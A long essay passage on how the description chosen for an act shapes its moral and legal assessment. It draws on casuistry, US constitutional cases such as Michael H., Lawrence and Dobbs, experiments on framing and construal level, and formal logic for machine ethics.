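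Casuists begin with a case on which nearly everyone agrees. They then change its circumstances a little at a time, asking at each step whether the new case is still more like the first than like some other clear case with the opposite verdict. They become less confident in their answer as they move further from the clear cases. The older casuists also had a checklist of circumstances: who did the act, to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means.

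For the five-year sentence, we might begin with two clear cases:

- A judge gives the minimum to a thief who stole to feed his children and who gave himself up the next day. Few people would object.
- A judge gives the minimum to her own nephew because she loves him. Nearly everyone would object.

Both judges stayed within the law, so "she applied the law" doesn't help us decide which of them our judge resembles. "She acted from compassion" doesn't help much either, since the second judge, the thief's aunt, may have felt plenty of it. The cases differ because any thief who did what the first one did could have earned the first judge's leniency, but only a relative could have received the second judge's. We can now ask what aroused our judge's compassion. Her case is close to the first if the thief had been caring for a dying parent, and close to the second if he reminded her of her son.

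So a comparison can show that a true description is irrelevant to a particular dispute, though it may matter in others. If the judge had given a three-year sentence, which the law forbids, the first question would be whether she applied the law.

Shelly Kagan uses the term "additive fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that each feature of an act adds the same amount to the verdict wherever it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the mistake with a pair of cases from James Rachels. A man will inherit the family house if his young cousin dies before him. He finds the boy unconscious in the bath. In the first case, he turns on the tap and drowns him. In the second, the water is already running, and he waits for the boy to drown. Rachels argued that one is as bad as the other, and that the distinction between killing and letting die therefore doesn't matter in itself.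 But even if the distinction makes no difference when the man wants the boy dead, it might make one when a doctor has too few beds for all her patients.

Casuists also need enough clear cases that people agree on. Paying a surrogate mother can be compared with paying a babysitter, which almost everyone accepts, or with paying a prostitute, which many people don't. Choosing a comparison means choosing a description of the agreement, either as a contract for child care or as payment for the intimate use of a woman's body. Nobody has a good general account of how to choose between comparisons, and people who disagree about surrogacy will tend to choose different ones.

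### Narrowing the rules

The American philosopher Henry Richardson proposed starting from the rules instead. In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), he argued that when two norms conflict, we can make one or both more specific, by adding details about who is to act, when, how or why, until they no longer conflict. This is an alternative to weighing the norms against each other, as Ross would, and to deducing an answer from one of them.

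Richardson limits how a norm can be narrowed. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the original one, and the added details must be relevant to the original. "Keep your promises on Tuesdays" fails because the day of the week has nothing to do with why promises matter. Whoever narrows the norm must then be able to defend the new one by showing that it fits with the other things she believes on reflection.

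Suppose the judge accepts two norms, "treat like cases alike" and "show compassion to offenders". If she takes both without qualification, the first appears to require seven years and the second five. She could narrow them as follows:

1. Give the same sentence to thieves whose offences, records and personal hardships are alike.
2. Show compassion to offenders by reducing their sentences for hardships that would earn the same reduction for anyone.

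Both norms now allow five years if this thief was caring for a dying parent and the others had no comparable hardship, but they point to seven if he merely had a sad face. She can also publish the norms so the next thief's lawyer can rely on them.

Another judge might narrow the first norm differently and say that only thieves who come before the same judge need get the same sentence. He could then give five years to the thief with the sad face, if he hadn't sentenced any of the others. To reject his version, we have to argue that it isn't relevant which judge a prisoner happened to get, just as Kantians had to argue about the relevance of Tom's birthday. Richardson's requirement that added details be relevant doesn't tell us which details are. Still, he has made the dispute easier to conduct, because each judge has to state the disputed detail.

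### Insight or partiality?

Relying on trained perception is open to a different objection. The judge who recognises remorse only in people who share her accent may have plenty of experience. Asked why one thief got five years and another eight, she can truthfully say that she saw remorse in the first and not in the second. A judge with real insight would give the same answer and feel just as certain.

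Murdoch accepts that moral vision can fail. She says some people would think that M "deludes herself" about D, perhaps because M can't bear to think of her son as unhappily married. Murdoch explains such failures by saying that selfish fantasy distorts what we see. But if the judge picked up her idea of remorse from the people who raised her, she could see wrongly without being selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Murdoch's philosophy leaves out such social sources of bad moral formation.

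One reply is that people share perceptions and can correct one another's. Murdoch suggests that M could get help from someone who knows D and whose way of thinking M can follow, much as a critic standing with us in front of a painting can help us to see it. Similarly, the judge could ask a colleague who sat through the hearing. This would help if the error were hers alone. But if all the judges in her court grew up in the same few streets, they may all miss the same thing, and their agreement will make them more confident. She would do better to ask somebody with a different upbringing, though she would then have to take that person's impressions seriously when they conflicted with her own.

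A more powerful check is to compare her decisions across many cases. Suppose 60 thieves with similar records apologised in her court. The 30 who had her accent got an average of five and a half years, and the other 30 got seven. She couldn't have noticed this by looking carefully at any one case. She might answer that the first group was more sorry. We could then give transcripts of the apologies to readers who don't know how the speakers sounded. If these readers find as much remorse in one group as in the other, she was probably responding to the accent.

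This gives us a way to detect some kinds of partiality without first agreeing on the right sentence. The objection was that we couldn't do this. The method still isn't conclusive, because a transcript leaves out tears and tone of voice, which may be good evidence of remorse. We also had to decide beforehand to note an apology, a record and an accent, and the judge could become perfectly consistent by giving everybody eight years.

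The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that a court can always find some difference between the case before it and an earlier one, but that the law still requires practical consistency. Judges, too, must therefore say in public which differences count, and American judges have argued explicitly about how general a description should be.

### The father in *Michael H.*

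The Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids states to deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court has read this as protecting some liberties that the text doesn't mention, especially those with deep roots in the country's traditions. To decide whether a person's conduct is protected, the Court has to describe it. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), it struck down a ban on using contraceptives. We can describe the right it recognised as a right to use contraceptives or as a right to make decisions about having children. The second description has obvious consequences for abortion, while the first has almost none.

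The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the problem openly in *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989). Carole, who was married to Gerald, had a daughter, Victoria. Blood tests showed a probability of more than 98 per cent that the father was a neighbour, Michael. He had at times lived with Carole and Victoria and had treated the girl as his daughter. Californian law presumed that the husband was the father and didn't allow Michael to prove otherwise. Michael claimed a constitutional right to maintain his relationship with Victoria.

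Justice William Brennan thought the Court should ask whether American tradition protects parenthood, which it clearly does. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the main opinion, asked whether it protects the natural father of a child conceived in adultery, and found that it does not. In footnote 6, he objected that Brennan had no basis for stopping at parenthood and could as easily have chosen family relationships, or emotional attachments in general. Scalia's rule was to use the most specific level at which a relevant tradition protects the claimed right or denies it protection. If there had been no tradition about fathers of children conceived in adultery, he would have gone up one level, to the traditions about natural fathers. He feared that judges who could choose the level would choose whichever one gave the result they wanted.

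Michael lost five to four, but only Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined Scalia's footnote. Justice O'Connor, in her separate opinion in *Michael H. v. Gerald D.*, declined to join it because the Court had sometimes described traditions more generally than it needed to. She cited *Griswold* and *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 decision that struck down bans on marriage between people of different races. *Loving* is a damaging example for Scalia because many states had long forbidden such marriages, so at the most specific level there was a tradition of denying the right. Tradition supported the Lovings only if the Court described what they wanted simply as marriage, without mentioning race.

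The legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Michael Dorf denied that Scalia had found a value-neutral method. They argued that there is no single scale on which one description of a right is more specific than another. For example, "natural father of a child conceived in adultery" and "natural father who has lived with his daughter" are both more specific than "natural father", but neither is more specific than the other. Scalia used the first, which counts against Michael, and the second would have counted for him. There may be no tradition either way about fathers who fit both descriptions. Scalia's rule then requires a more general description, but dropping either detail would produce one, and the rule doesn't specify which to drop.

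Scalia could answer, probably correctly, that his rule leaves judges less freedom than no rule would. But the freedom that remains is harder to see, because a judge who has chosen the details can then present the result as something he found in the historical record. The rule is also not neutral between the parties. When the law has long treated a narrowly defined group badly, the rule makes that treatment a reason to continue it.

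### *Bowers* and *Lawrence*

The Court twice considered laws against sex between men and described the conduct differently each time. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), a police officer had found Michael Hardwick having oral sex with another man in his bedroom in Georgia. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, asked whether the Constitution gives homosexuals a fundamental right to engage in sodomy. He found a long tradition of punishing it and upheld the law. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought the case was about the right to be let alone.

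*Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) overruled *Bowers*. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that describing the issue as a right to certain sexual conduct demeaned the people who claimed it, as saying that marriage is just about the right to have sexual intercourse would demean a married couple. He asked instead whether adults may choose their own private relationships without the state treating them as criminals.

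White's description of the conduct was more specific than Kennedy's in some respects and less specific in others. White mentioned that the people involved were homosexual, although the Georgia law also covered the same conduct between men and women. His question left out that Hardwick was at home and that his partner was a consenting adult. Kennedy mentioned both privacy and adulthood but left out the physical details.

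Kennedy also challenged White's history. Early American sodomy laws applied to men and women alike, and states began to single out same-sex couples only in the 1970s. The long tradition therefore forbade certain acts, whoever performed them. If we add "between people of the same sex" to the description, most of that tradition no longer matches it. The extra detail weakens White's case, though a judge following Scalia's rule might have expected it to weaken Hardwick's claim.

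Kennedy's description also needed limits. Scalia, in dissent, warned that *Lawrence* put many other laws in doubt, including those against bigamy and prostitution. Kennedy had tried to prevent this by noting that the case didn't involve minors, coercion, public conduct or prostitution. In effect he was specifying a norm in Richardson's way, by saying who may act, where and how. His critics could accept these limits and still ask why consent and privacy are the details that matter.

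### *Dobbs*

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, which had recognised a right to abortion in 1973. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion asked whether a right to abortion has deep roots in American history. He concluded that it does not, because three-quarters of the states had made abortion a crime at any stage of pregnancy by 1868, when they ratified the Fourteenth Amendment. He refused to treat abortion as part of a broader right to autonomy, arguing that reasoning at such a high level of generality could also establish rights to use illegal drugs or engage in prostitution.

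That is a fair objection to "autonomy" as a complete description, since hardly anybody believes that people have a right to do whatever they choose. But it doesn't show that "abortion" is the right level of description. The three dissenting justices pointed out that the older common law had not treated abortion as a crime before quickening, when a woman first feels the foetus move. "Abortion before quickening" is more specific than "abortion", and the history supports the right considerably better under the narrower description. Alito replied that a legislature may leave something unpunished without anyone having a right to do it. This is true, but it means the outcome depends on what counts as a tradition of protecting a right, as well as on how narrowly we describe the conduct.

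The majority also had to explain why its decision didn't threaten *Griswold* and *Lawrence*, since a court in 1868 would hardly have recognised a right to contraception or to sex between men. Alito answered that abortion is different because it destroys potential life. He distinguished the cases by including a result of the act in its description. The dissenters objected that this difference had played no part in his historical test, and that the earlier rights would also fail the test if he applied it in the same way. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the dissenters about the test and wanted the Court to reconsider the earlier decisions.

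*Dobbs* fixed the description for American courts, because lower courts have to follow the majority, but it gave the dissenters no reason to think the description was correct. An appeal court could do something similar for the thieves by ruling that judges must compare offenders only by the value of what they stole and their previous convictions. The judge would then know which description to use the next time she pitied someone. But the thief who had been caring for a dying parent could still say the court had left out the most important fact about him.

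## Do people judge an act differently when it is described differently?

Psychologists have studied how people describe acts to themselves and how moral judgements change when someone else chooses the words. The evidence about other people's words is much stronger.

### "How" and "why"

In the 1980s, the American psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner proposed action identification theory, which concerns what people think they are doing when they act. They distinguished low-level descriptions of how someone does a thing from high-level descriptions of why. A man locking his door may think that he is putting a key in the lock or that he is securing the house. He secures the house by putting the key in the lock, so the by-relation also connects the ways an agent can describe his own act. According to Vallacher and Wegner, people tend to settle on the higher-level description while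 an act goes smoothly and switch to a lower-level one when it goes wrong. For example, a judge signing a court order may think of herself as sentencing a thief, but if her pen runs dry, she will think of herself as trying to make the pen work.

Vallacher and Wegner also wrote the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire in which people choose a "how" or a "why" description for each of 25 everyday acts. The more often someone chooses "why", the more abstractly they are assumed to be thinking.

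Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory predicts that people think more abstractly about something when it is distant in time or space, concerns someone unlike themselves, or is unlikely to happen. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year beforehand, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from her hotel.

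### Wrongs committed next year

Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, applied construal level theory to ethics. They reasoned that moral principles are abstract, whereas excuses depend on the details of a situation. They therefore predicted that people would judge distant wrongs more harshly than near ones, and distant good deeds more favourably.

Four studies in Israel seemed to confirm this. In one story, a woman cleaned her house with an old Israeli flag. According to *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences*, people who imagined such acts in the distant future preferred descriptions like "desecrating a national symbol" to ones like "cutting a flag into rags". In another study, 58 people read about three wrongs with mitigating details, such as a brother and sister who have sex but use birth control and agree to do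 it only once. Those who imagined the events happening next year condemned them more than those who imagined them tomorrow. A study of 40 people found that people judged more harshly when they took another person's viewpoint than when they took their own. The last study in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* found that people admired good deeds, such as adopting a disabled child, more when the deeds were further off in time.

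Han Gong and Douglas Medin found the opposite in the United States in 2012. They asked 34 students either how or why they would look after their health, and then repeated the question about each answer. The "how" questions were meant to make students think concretely, and the "why" questions abstractly, before they read the stories. Those who answered "how" questions judged the wrongs more harshly. Gong and Medin also repeated the comparison between tomorrow and next year with 36 students, who this time judged the nearer wrongs to be worse.

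Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to settle the question in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. They registered their plans in advance, tested students in Belgrade with the original stories, and pooled their data with those of the earlier laboratories.

| What differed between the groups | Belgrade sample | Belgrade result | Pooled sample | Pooled result |
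|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongs imagined tomorrow or next year | 116 | No difference | 210 | No difference |
| Wrongs judged from one's own or another person's viewpoint | 105 | Harsher from another's viewpoint | 145 | Harsher from another's viewpoint |
| Good deeds imagined tomorrow or next year | 84 | No difference | 131 | No difference |
| "How" or "why" questions beforehand | 48 | Harsher after "how" | 163 | Harsher after "how" |

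The results therefore matched the theory's prediction for viewpoint but not for time, and the direct test of abstraction showed the opposite of what the theory predicted. Žeželj and Jokić suggest that "how" questions might lead people to picture an act vividly, or that the mitigating details might have sounded like poor excuses. Neither suggestion explains why the viewpoint result matched the prediction. That result may also have another explanation. To create distance, the experimenters asked students to think of a particular person they knew and judge from a third-person viewpoint. A student who did this may have reported what that person would think, without thinking any more abstractly herself.

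Part of the trouble may be that the word "abstract" covers both descriptions that excuse an act and descriptions that condemn it. Asking why the judge gave the thief five years leads to her aim, which was to spare him. Asking which principle she broke may lead to "treated like offenders differently". Both descriptions are more abstract than "signed an order", but the first gives us a reason to excuse her and the second a reason to blame her. Similarly, "desecrating a national symbol" is more abstract than "cutting a flag into rags", but it also condemns the act. People who chose it may have been expressing their disapproval as much as showing how abstractly they were thinking.

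### Does distance make people think abstractly?

All of this assumes that distance makes people's thinking more abstract. Calderon and colleagues tested this in 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Each participant filled in a version of the Behavior Identification Form about acts that were either near or distant in one respect. The researchers measured the effect of distance in *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

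Imagining an act as happening next year rather than tomorrow had an effect of *d* = 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. On a 19-item version of the form, people chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow. The effects of distance in space and of unlikelihood were smaller still, and could easily have been zero. Participants did notice the distances, since they rated next year as much further away than tomorrow. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 would take nearly 5,000 people, whereas the typical earlier experiment had 70.

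Social distance had a larger effect (*d* = −0.27), but it was the opposite of the one predicted, as people described those close to them more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues then asked 302 other people to compare the two descriptions of each act, and these people found the abstract ones considerably more positive. The original participants had apparently been choosing the nicer description for people they felt close to, and the effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for how positive the descriptions were. A questionnaire meant to measure the level of description can therefore easily measure evaluation instead, even though the two are distinct in principle.

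These experiments didn't collect moral judgements, and they used only one measure of abstraction. But a wider check also counted against the theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a paper given at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate when repeated with larger samples.

Distance might still affect which part of an act people attend to. In *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions of actors' proximal and distal intent*, participants rated how responsible a man called Alex was for what he did. The paper reports no difference in overall harshness between people near to Alex and people far from him. But when Alex had the harmful goal in mind, his rating rose by 1.83 points among those far from him and by only 0.83 among those near. *Observers' motivated sensitivity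 to stigmatized actors' intent* describes a similar result for distance in time. People gave more weight to a killer's goal than to his control over the physical movement when the fatal blow was struck 75 years ago rather than two weeks ago. These findings would fit the contrast between "why" and "how", but they come from a body of research that has replicated badly, so they need repeating with larger samples.

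Even if distance reliably affects moral judgement, the reason may not be that people describe the act differently. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* sets out an evolutionary argument that people should condemn nearby wrongs more, because doing so does more to deter attacks on themselves and win allies. On this view, people could describe a near and a distant theft in the same way and still condemn the near one more harshly.

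There is no good evidence that people judge a wrong more harshly merely because it will happen next year. Taking someone else's viewpoint may make judgements harsher, and so may thinking about "how". But the samples are small, and neither result shows that a change of description caused the effect.

### Killing one or saving five

A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog distinguishes priming, where an unrelated task is supposed to influence how people think, from framing, where the experimenter changes the wording of the question. A series of priming experiments have failed badly, while research on framing still looks solid.

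The best-known framing experiment is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem of 1981. In it, a disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the certain programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when the description said that 400 people would die.

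Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave participants moral dilemmas that described the same outcomes in different words. Half the participants read about killing people and half about saving people, and the wording strongly influenced their answers. In a version of Foot's tram case, a bystander can switch a runaway trolley away from five workmen towards one. More people agreed with switching when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one.

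Someone who hears only that the judge "applied the law" doesn't know about the other thieves, so he has a good reason to change his mind when he learns of them. But everyone in the trolley experiment knew that five people would live and one would die. The wording only directed their attention to one of these facts.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined the results of 146 experiments on positive and negative wording, with 49,564 participants in total. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was medium-sized (*d* = 0.50). Suspiciously many results only just reached statistical significance, which suggests that journals had rejected weaker results or that researchers had adjusted their analyses. A statistical correction for missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.22, which is small but still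 clearly above zero.

More than four-fifths of the effects that McDonald and colleagues compared came from the disease problem or variations on it. These effects show that people treat a sure loss differently from a sure gain, but they are weaker evidence about how people respond to descriptions such as "spared him" and "withheld deserved punishment". The average effect outside the original disease problem was 0.46 before the correction, so the effect isn't confined to that problem. But we can't assume it would be the same size for the judge's sentence.

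### Are moral intuitions unreliable?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, argues that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable. If a person calls an act right under one wording and wrong under an equivalent one, one of her answers must be mistaken, even if we don't know which. He concludes that we shouldn't trust such intuitions until we have confirmed them by reasoning from something else.

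Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that framing makes moral intuitions unreliable only if it is likely to determine what a person believes. She discusses an experiment in which people rated a lie that Nick tells Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Each person rated the lie with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who began with the stranger, 88 per cent rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66 per cent of those who began with the friend. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined the answer for 22 per cent of people, and that the other 78 per cent would have given the same answer either way.

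This inference does not follow, because people may change their judgements in opposite directions. Suppose that reversing the order would lead 34 people in every hundred to drop the view that the lie to a friend is worse, and 12 others to adopt it. The total would still fall from 88 to 66, but 46 people would have changed their minds. The experiment therefore shows only that the order affects the judgements of between 22 and 46 per cent of people. McDonald and colleagues also object that Demaree-Cotton's method hides differences between people and between types of judgement.

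Her general point may still be right. If 46 per cent of people would change their minds depending on the order, each of them would be right in one order and wrong in the other. If both orders were equally common, order would cause wrong answers in 23 per cent of cases. That is well below the 45 per cent chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong considered clearly too high, though people may also be wrong for other reasons.

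Researchers have to show the same people both versions to find out how many of them change their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing and concluded that the case against some moral judgements was stronger than before. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) adds that framing can change how strongly people hold an opinion even if the opinion stays the same. This matters when a judge is choosing between five and seven years in prison, because she may agree under both descriptions that the thief deserves prison but feel less sure under one that he deserves a long sentence.

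Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that high levels of academic expertise in philosophy, even on the issues in question, didn't appear to reduce the effects of framing or order in the scenarios they tested.

Both sides could agree that how much unreliability we should accept depends on what is at stake. The experiments also threaten Ross's theory less than they might seem to, because he claimed certainty only for general principles, and experiments on whether to switch a trolley mostly concern verdicts on particular acts. They do give the judge good reason to consider her sentence under several true descriptions before passing it, but if her opinion changes, she will need another way to find out which description misled her.

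People can also frame their own acts. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "euphemistic labelling" for making harmful conduct easier by giving it a harmless name, as when soldiers call dead civilians "collateral damage". He cited an experiment in which adults treated others more aggressively when the experimenters presented the aggression as a game. This is more worrying than a shift in an onlooker's opinion, because the name can make someone more likely to cause harm in the first place.

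### Trees in the mind

The legal philosopher John Mikhail proposes that people turn a story into a mental representation of what the agent does, and judge that representation rather than the words themselves. He draws these representations as act trees, adapting Goldman's diagrams of level-generation. The agent's means and end form the trunk, and side effects branch off it.

Suppose we hear that a man diverts the trolley from five people towards one. On Mikhail's account, we unconsciously do the following:

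1. We put the events in order: he throws the switch, the trolley turns, and it hits the man on the side track.
2. We work out what causes what. Turning the trolley both saves the five and kills the one.
3. We classify the effects as good or bad. Saving the five is good, and the death is bad.
4. We work out what he intends, presuming that he aims at the good effect unless something shows otherwise.
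5. We identify acts that the law would recognise, such as battery, which is roughly harmful contact with someone who hasn't consented.

We then apply something like the doctrine of double effect to the finished tree. In this case, the battery and the killing are on a side branch, so we may permit the act. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the trolley's path. Hitting him with the trolley is a means of stopping it, so the battery is on the trunk. Mikhail doesn't need to decide whether the man's death is also a means, so he avoids the closeness problem much as Quinn does.

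Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, describe it as puzzling that people tend to approve of switching a trolley onto one person to save five, but not of pushing one person in front of it to save five. In an online survey that Marc Hauser, Mikhail and others published in 2007, 85 per cent permitted switching and 12 per cent permitted pushing. Those cases differ in many ways, so the survey included a closer pair. In both, a man throws a switch that sends the trolley round a loop leading back to the five. In the first version, a heavy man on the loop will stop the trolley. In the second, a heavy object will stop it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. The man's body is a means only in the first version, where 56 per cent permitted throwing the switch, compared with 72 per cent in the second.

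This is good evidence that people notice whether a harm is a means, since little else differs between the loop cases. But the gap is only 16 points, compared with 73 for the original pair, so something else must explain most of the reluctance to push. In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues tested whether it matters how the agent makes the man fall. When the agent pushed him off the footbridge, 31 per cent of participants approved, compared with 63 per cent when the agent dropped him through a trapdoor by throwing a distant switch. The man's body stops the trolley in both versions, so a tree of means and side effects can't by itself explain the difference.

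Sydney Levine, Alan Leslie and Mikhail tested the trees more directly in *The Mental Representation of Human Action* (2018). They used questions about language to find out how people connected the parts of an act. If people represent hitting the man as a means, for example, they should find it natural to say that the agent stopped the trolley by causing it to hit him. This method is an important improvement on inferring the tree from the moral verdict, because a theorist who draws the tree only after seeing the verdict can make almost any verdict fit. The answers for two classic dilemmas broadly supported the predicted trees, but some were surprising, and the researchers ran three further studies to explain them.

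The main criticism is that moral judgement seems to influence the tree as well as result from it. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, the chairman of a company starts a programme to make money, knowing that it will also affect the environment, which he doesn't care about. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent of participants said he harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally. The effect was a by-product of his plan both times, so people who call only the harm intentional appear to be using its badness to decide what he intended.

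Mikhail can answer that his third step classifies effects as good or bad before the fourth assigns intentions. People would then need to know that pollution is bad, but not yet whether the chairman acted wrongly. This is reasonable, but it means that people already use some of their morals in drawing the tree, rather than applying them later to a neutral description. The answer also assumes that people agree about which effects are bad. Someone who thinks it bad that one thief got less prison time than the others will draw the judge's tree differently from someone who thinks only about that thief's years in prison.

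### How many things did she do?

Ulatowski found that people also count acts differently depending on whether the outcomes are good or bad. Goldman had said he wanted to explain the common-sense view of action, but neither he nor Ginet had asked the public. Ulatowski concludes in a 2012 article that no single theory, whether Davidson's view that there is one act or Goldman's view that there are many, fits what people say in every case.

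This is a problem for anyone who defends a theory of action by appealing to common sense. It doesn't refute Davidson or Goldman if their theories concern what acts are, rather than what most people think. Ginet wanted a more precise notion than the ordinary one. Ulatowski replies that ordinary people can be precise when they need to be, as jurors are when they ask whether a defendant planned to kill someone or acted in self-defence.

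It is also possible that, when the outcome is bad, people take the question of how many things someone did to mean how many things he is accountable for.

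## How do machines that reason with rules get their descriptions of acts?

If Mikhail is right, people who hear about a trolley case unconsciously construct an act tree. A programmer who wants a machine to judge the same case has to supply the parts of the tree in a form it can use. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) remark in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* that Mikhail's notation isn't exact enough for this.

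A rule-based system holds facts and rules in symbols that its designers have defined, and derives whatever follows from them. Suppose a program for checking sentences has symbols for the offence, the number of years and the range in the statute. Given the thief's five years, it will report that the sentence is lawful. It has no symbol for other people's sentences, so it can't report that other thieves got seven or eight years, and its output won't show that anything is missing. Adding a symbol for the court's usual sentence would let the programmer write a rule about equal treatment, which the same five years might break. Whoever chooses the symbols therefore chooses the level of description before the program runs.

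### Kant's test in modal logic

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, wrote a version of Kant's universal test in modal logic, the logic of what is possible and necessary. They apply it to action plans, which are rules of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". An action plan is roughly a maxim written for a computer:

C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

Here *a* is the agent, C(a) states the reasons that apply to the agent, and A(a) states what the agent will do. The arrow means that the agent regards those reasons as justifying that act, not that C(a) logically implies A(a).

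In their example, someone steals a wristwatch from an open display because he would like a new watch and can get away with taking one. They define three symbols:

- C₁(a): *a* would like to possess an item on display in a shop.
- C₂(a): *a* can get away with stealing the item.
- A₁(a): *a* will steal the item.

The thief's plan is (C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a)) ⇒ₐ A₁(a), where ∧ means "and". The plan is ethical only if the following is true:

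◇ₐ P( ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a) )

P means that something is physically possible, ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe it, and ∀x means that what follows holds for every agent *x*. In words, the thief must be able to rationally believe that it is physically possible for everyone with these reasons to steal while he still wants the item, can still get away with stealing it, and steals it. He can't rationally believe this, because shops would install security measures. The formula is false, so the theft is unethical.

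Logic alone can't show that the formula is false, because that depends on how shops would behave. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners. An earlier version of the work, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018), described the goal as removing any reliance on human moral intuitions, although a person must still supply factual knowledge. But "he stole an item" and "he stole a watch" are both facts, and somebody has to decide which to put in the plan.

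### A watch or an item?

Kim and colleagues require an action plan to state the most general set of conditions that the agent takes as justifying the act. If a thief steals a watch, his plan refers to an "item" rather than a "watch" because his justification doesn't depend on the item being a watch.

We can test this requirement by breaking it, replacing "item" with "watch" throughout. The thief must then believe that he could still get away with it if everyone in his circumstances stole watches. Shops would lock up their watches, so the plan fails as before. The plan would pass only with details as rare and as hard to see as Tom's birthday in the false-promise case. If it covered only people born on 29 February who want a green-dialled diving watch made in 1968, shops would lose very few watches to such people and would probably change nothing, so the formula would be true.

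The requirement rules out this plan, much as O'Neill's early answer ruled out Tom's. The thief would have stolen even without the birthday or the dial, so neither is part of what he takes to justify the theft.

The requirement works less well against a sincere eccentric. A collector might want many things he sees in shops but think theft is justified only when it completes his set of 1968 diving watches. The most general condition that he thinks justifies theft then includes this rare detail. Few people share that condition, so his plan passes, even though he takes the same watch from the same display as the ordinary thief.

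Kim and colleagues could still condemn the collector, because they also require agents to maximise utility and to respect other people's autonomy. Roughly, an agent violates someone's autonomy if his plan is incompatible with one of her ethical plans and she hasn't given informed consent. The shopkeeper plans to sell the watch, which she can't do if the collector has stolen it.

This second test also depends on how the plans are written. In another example, a pedestrian steps into the road to catch a bus, and a bystander pulls him out of the path of a car. The pedestrian's plan is to cross if he wants the bus, the stop is on the other side and no cars are coming. The bystander acts only because a car is coming, so the reasons for the two plans can't both apply, and the plans don't conflict. Without "no cars are coming" in the pedestrian's plan, the bystander seems to violate his autonomy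 by saving his life, unless the shorter plan is itself unethical.

Machines raise a further problem for the demand for generality. We can refute the human thief by pointing out that he would have stolen whatever his birthday. But if a programmer writes the birthday into a robot's rule, the robot will steal only for people born on that day, and nothing in the program shows that the detail is a trick. Kim and colleagues treat the designer of an autonomous vehicle's software as the agent. This seems right, and it means we have to ask the designer why the rule includes the birthday.

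The designer might also split one plan into many. She could give a shopping robot ten thousand rules, each permitting it to steal one kind of product. Many of these rules might pass if tested separately, since shops could survive the loss of one obscure product. Together they amount to "steal any item". A checking program could merge them if it had a symbol for "item" and the designer had marked every product as an item.

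Sometimes a plan is too general. Kim and colleagues consider an ambulance that uses its siren and lights whenever they would get it to its destination sooner. If every ambulance did so on every trip, drivers would probably start to ignore sirens, so the plan fails. An obvious fix is to add "and the trip is an emergency". This makes the plan more specific, as the thief did with his birthday, but this detail describes what sirens are for. A designer will probably see the difference between the two details at once, but the formula doesn't show it.

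### Double effect by calculation

Other researchers have written programs that apply the doctrine of double effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention two earlier lines of work, by Berreby and colleagues and by Pereira and Saptawijaya, before presenting their own in a richer logic with symbols for what an agent knows, believes and intends. They tested it on trolley cases from experiments with human subjects. Their program checks four conditions, and for each of them somebody has to provide information:

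| Condition | What the program needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| The act isn't forbidden | A ranking of acts, such as forbidden, neutral and obligatory |
| The good effects outweigh the bad by a set margin | A number for each effect, the margin, and how far ahead to look |
| The agent intends a good effect and no bad one | The agent's intentions, or rules for inferring them |
| No bad effect is a means to a good one | The facts of the case and what causes what |

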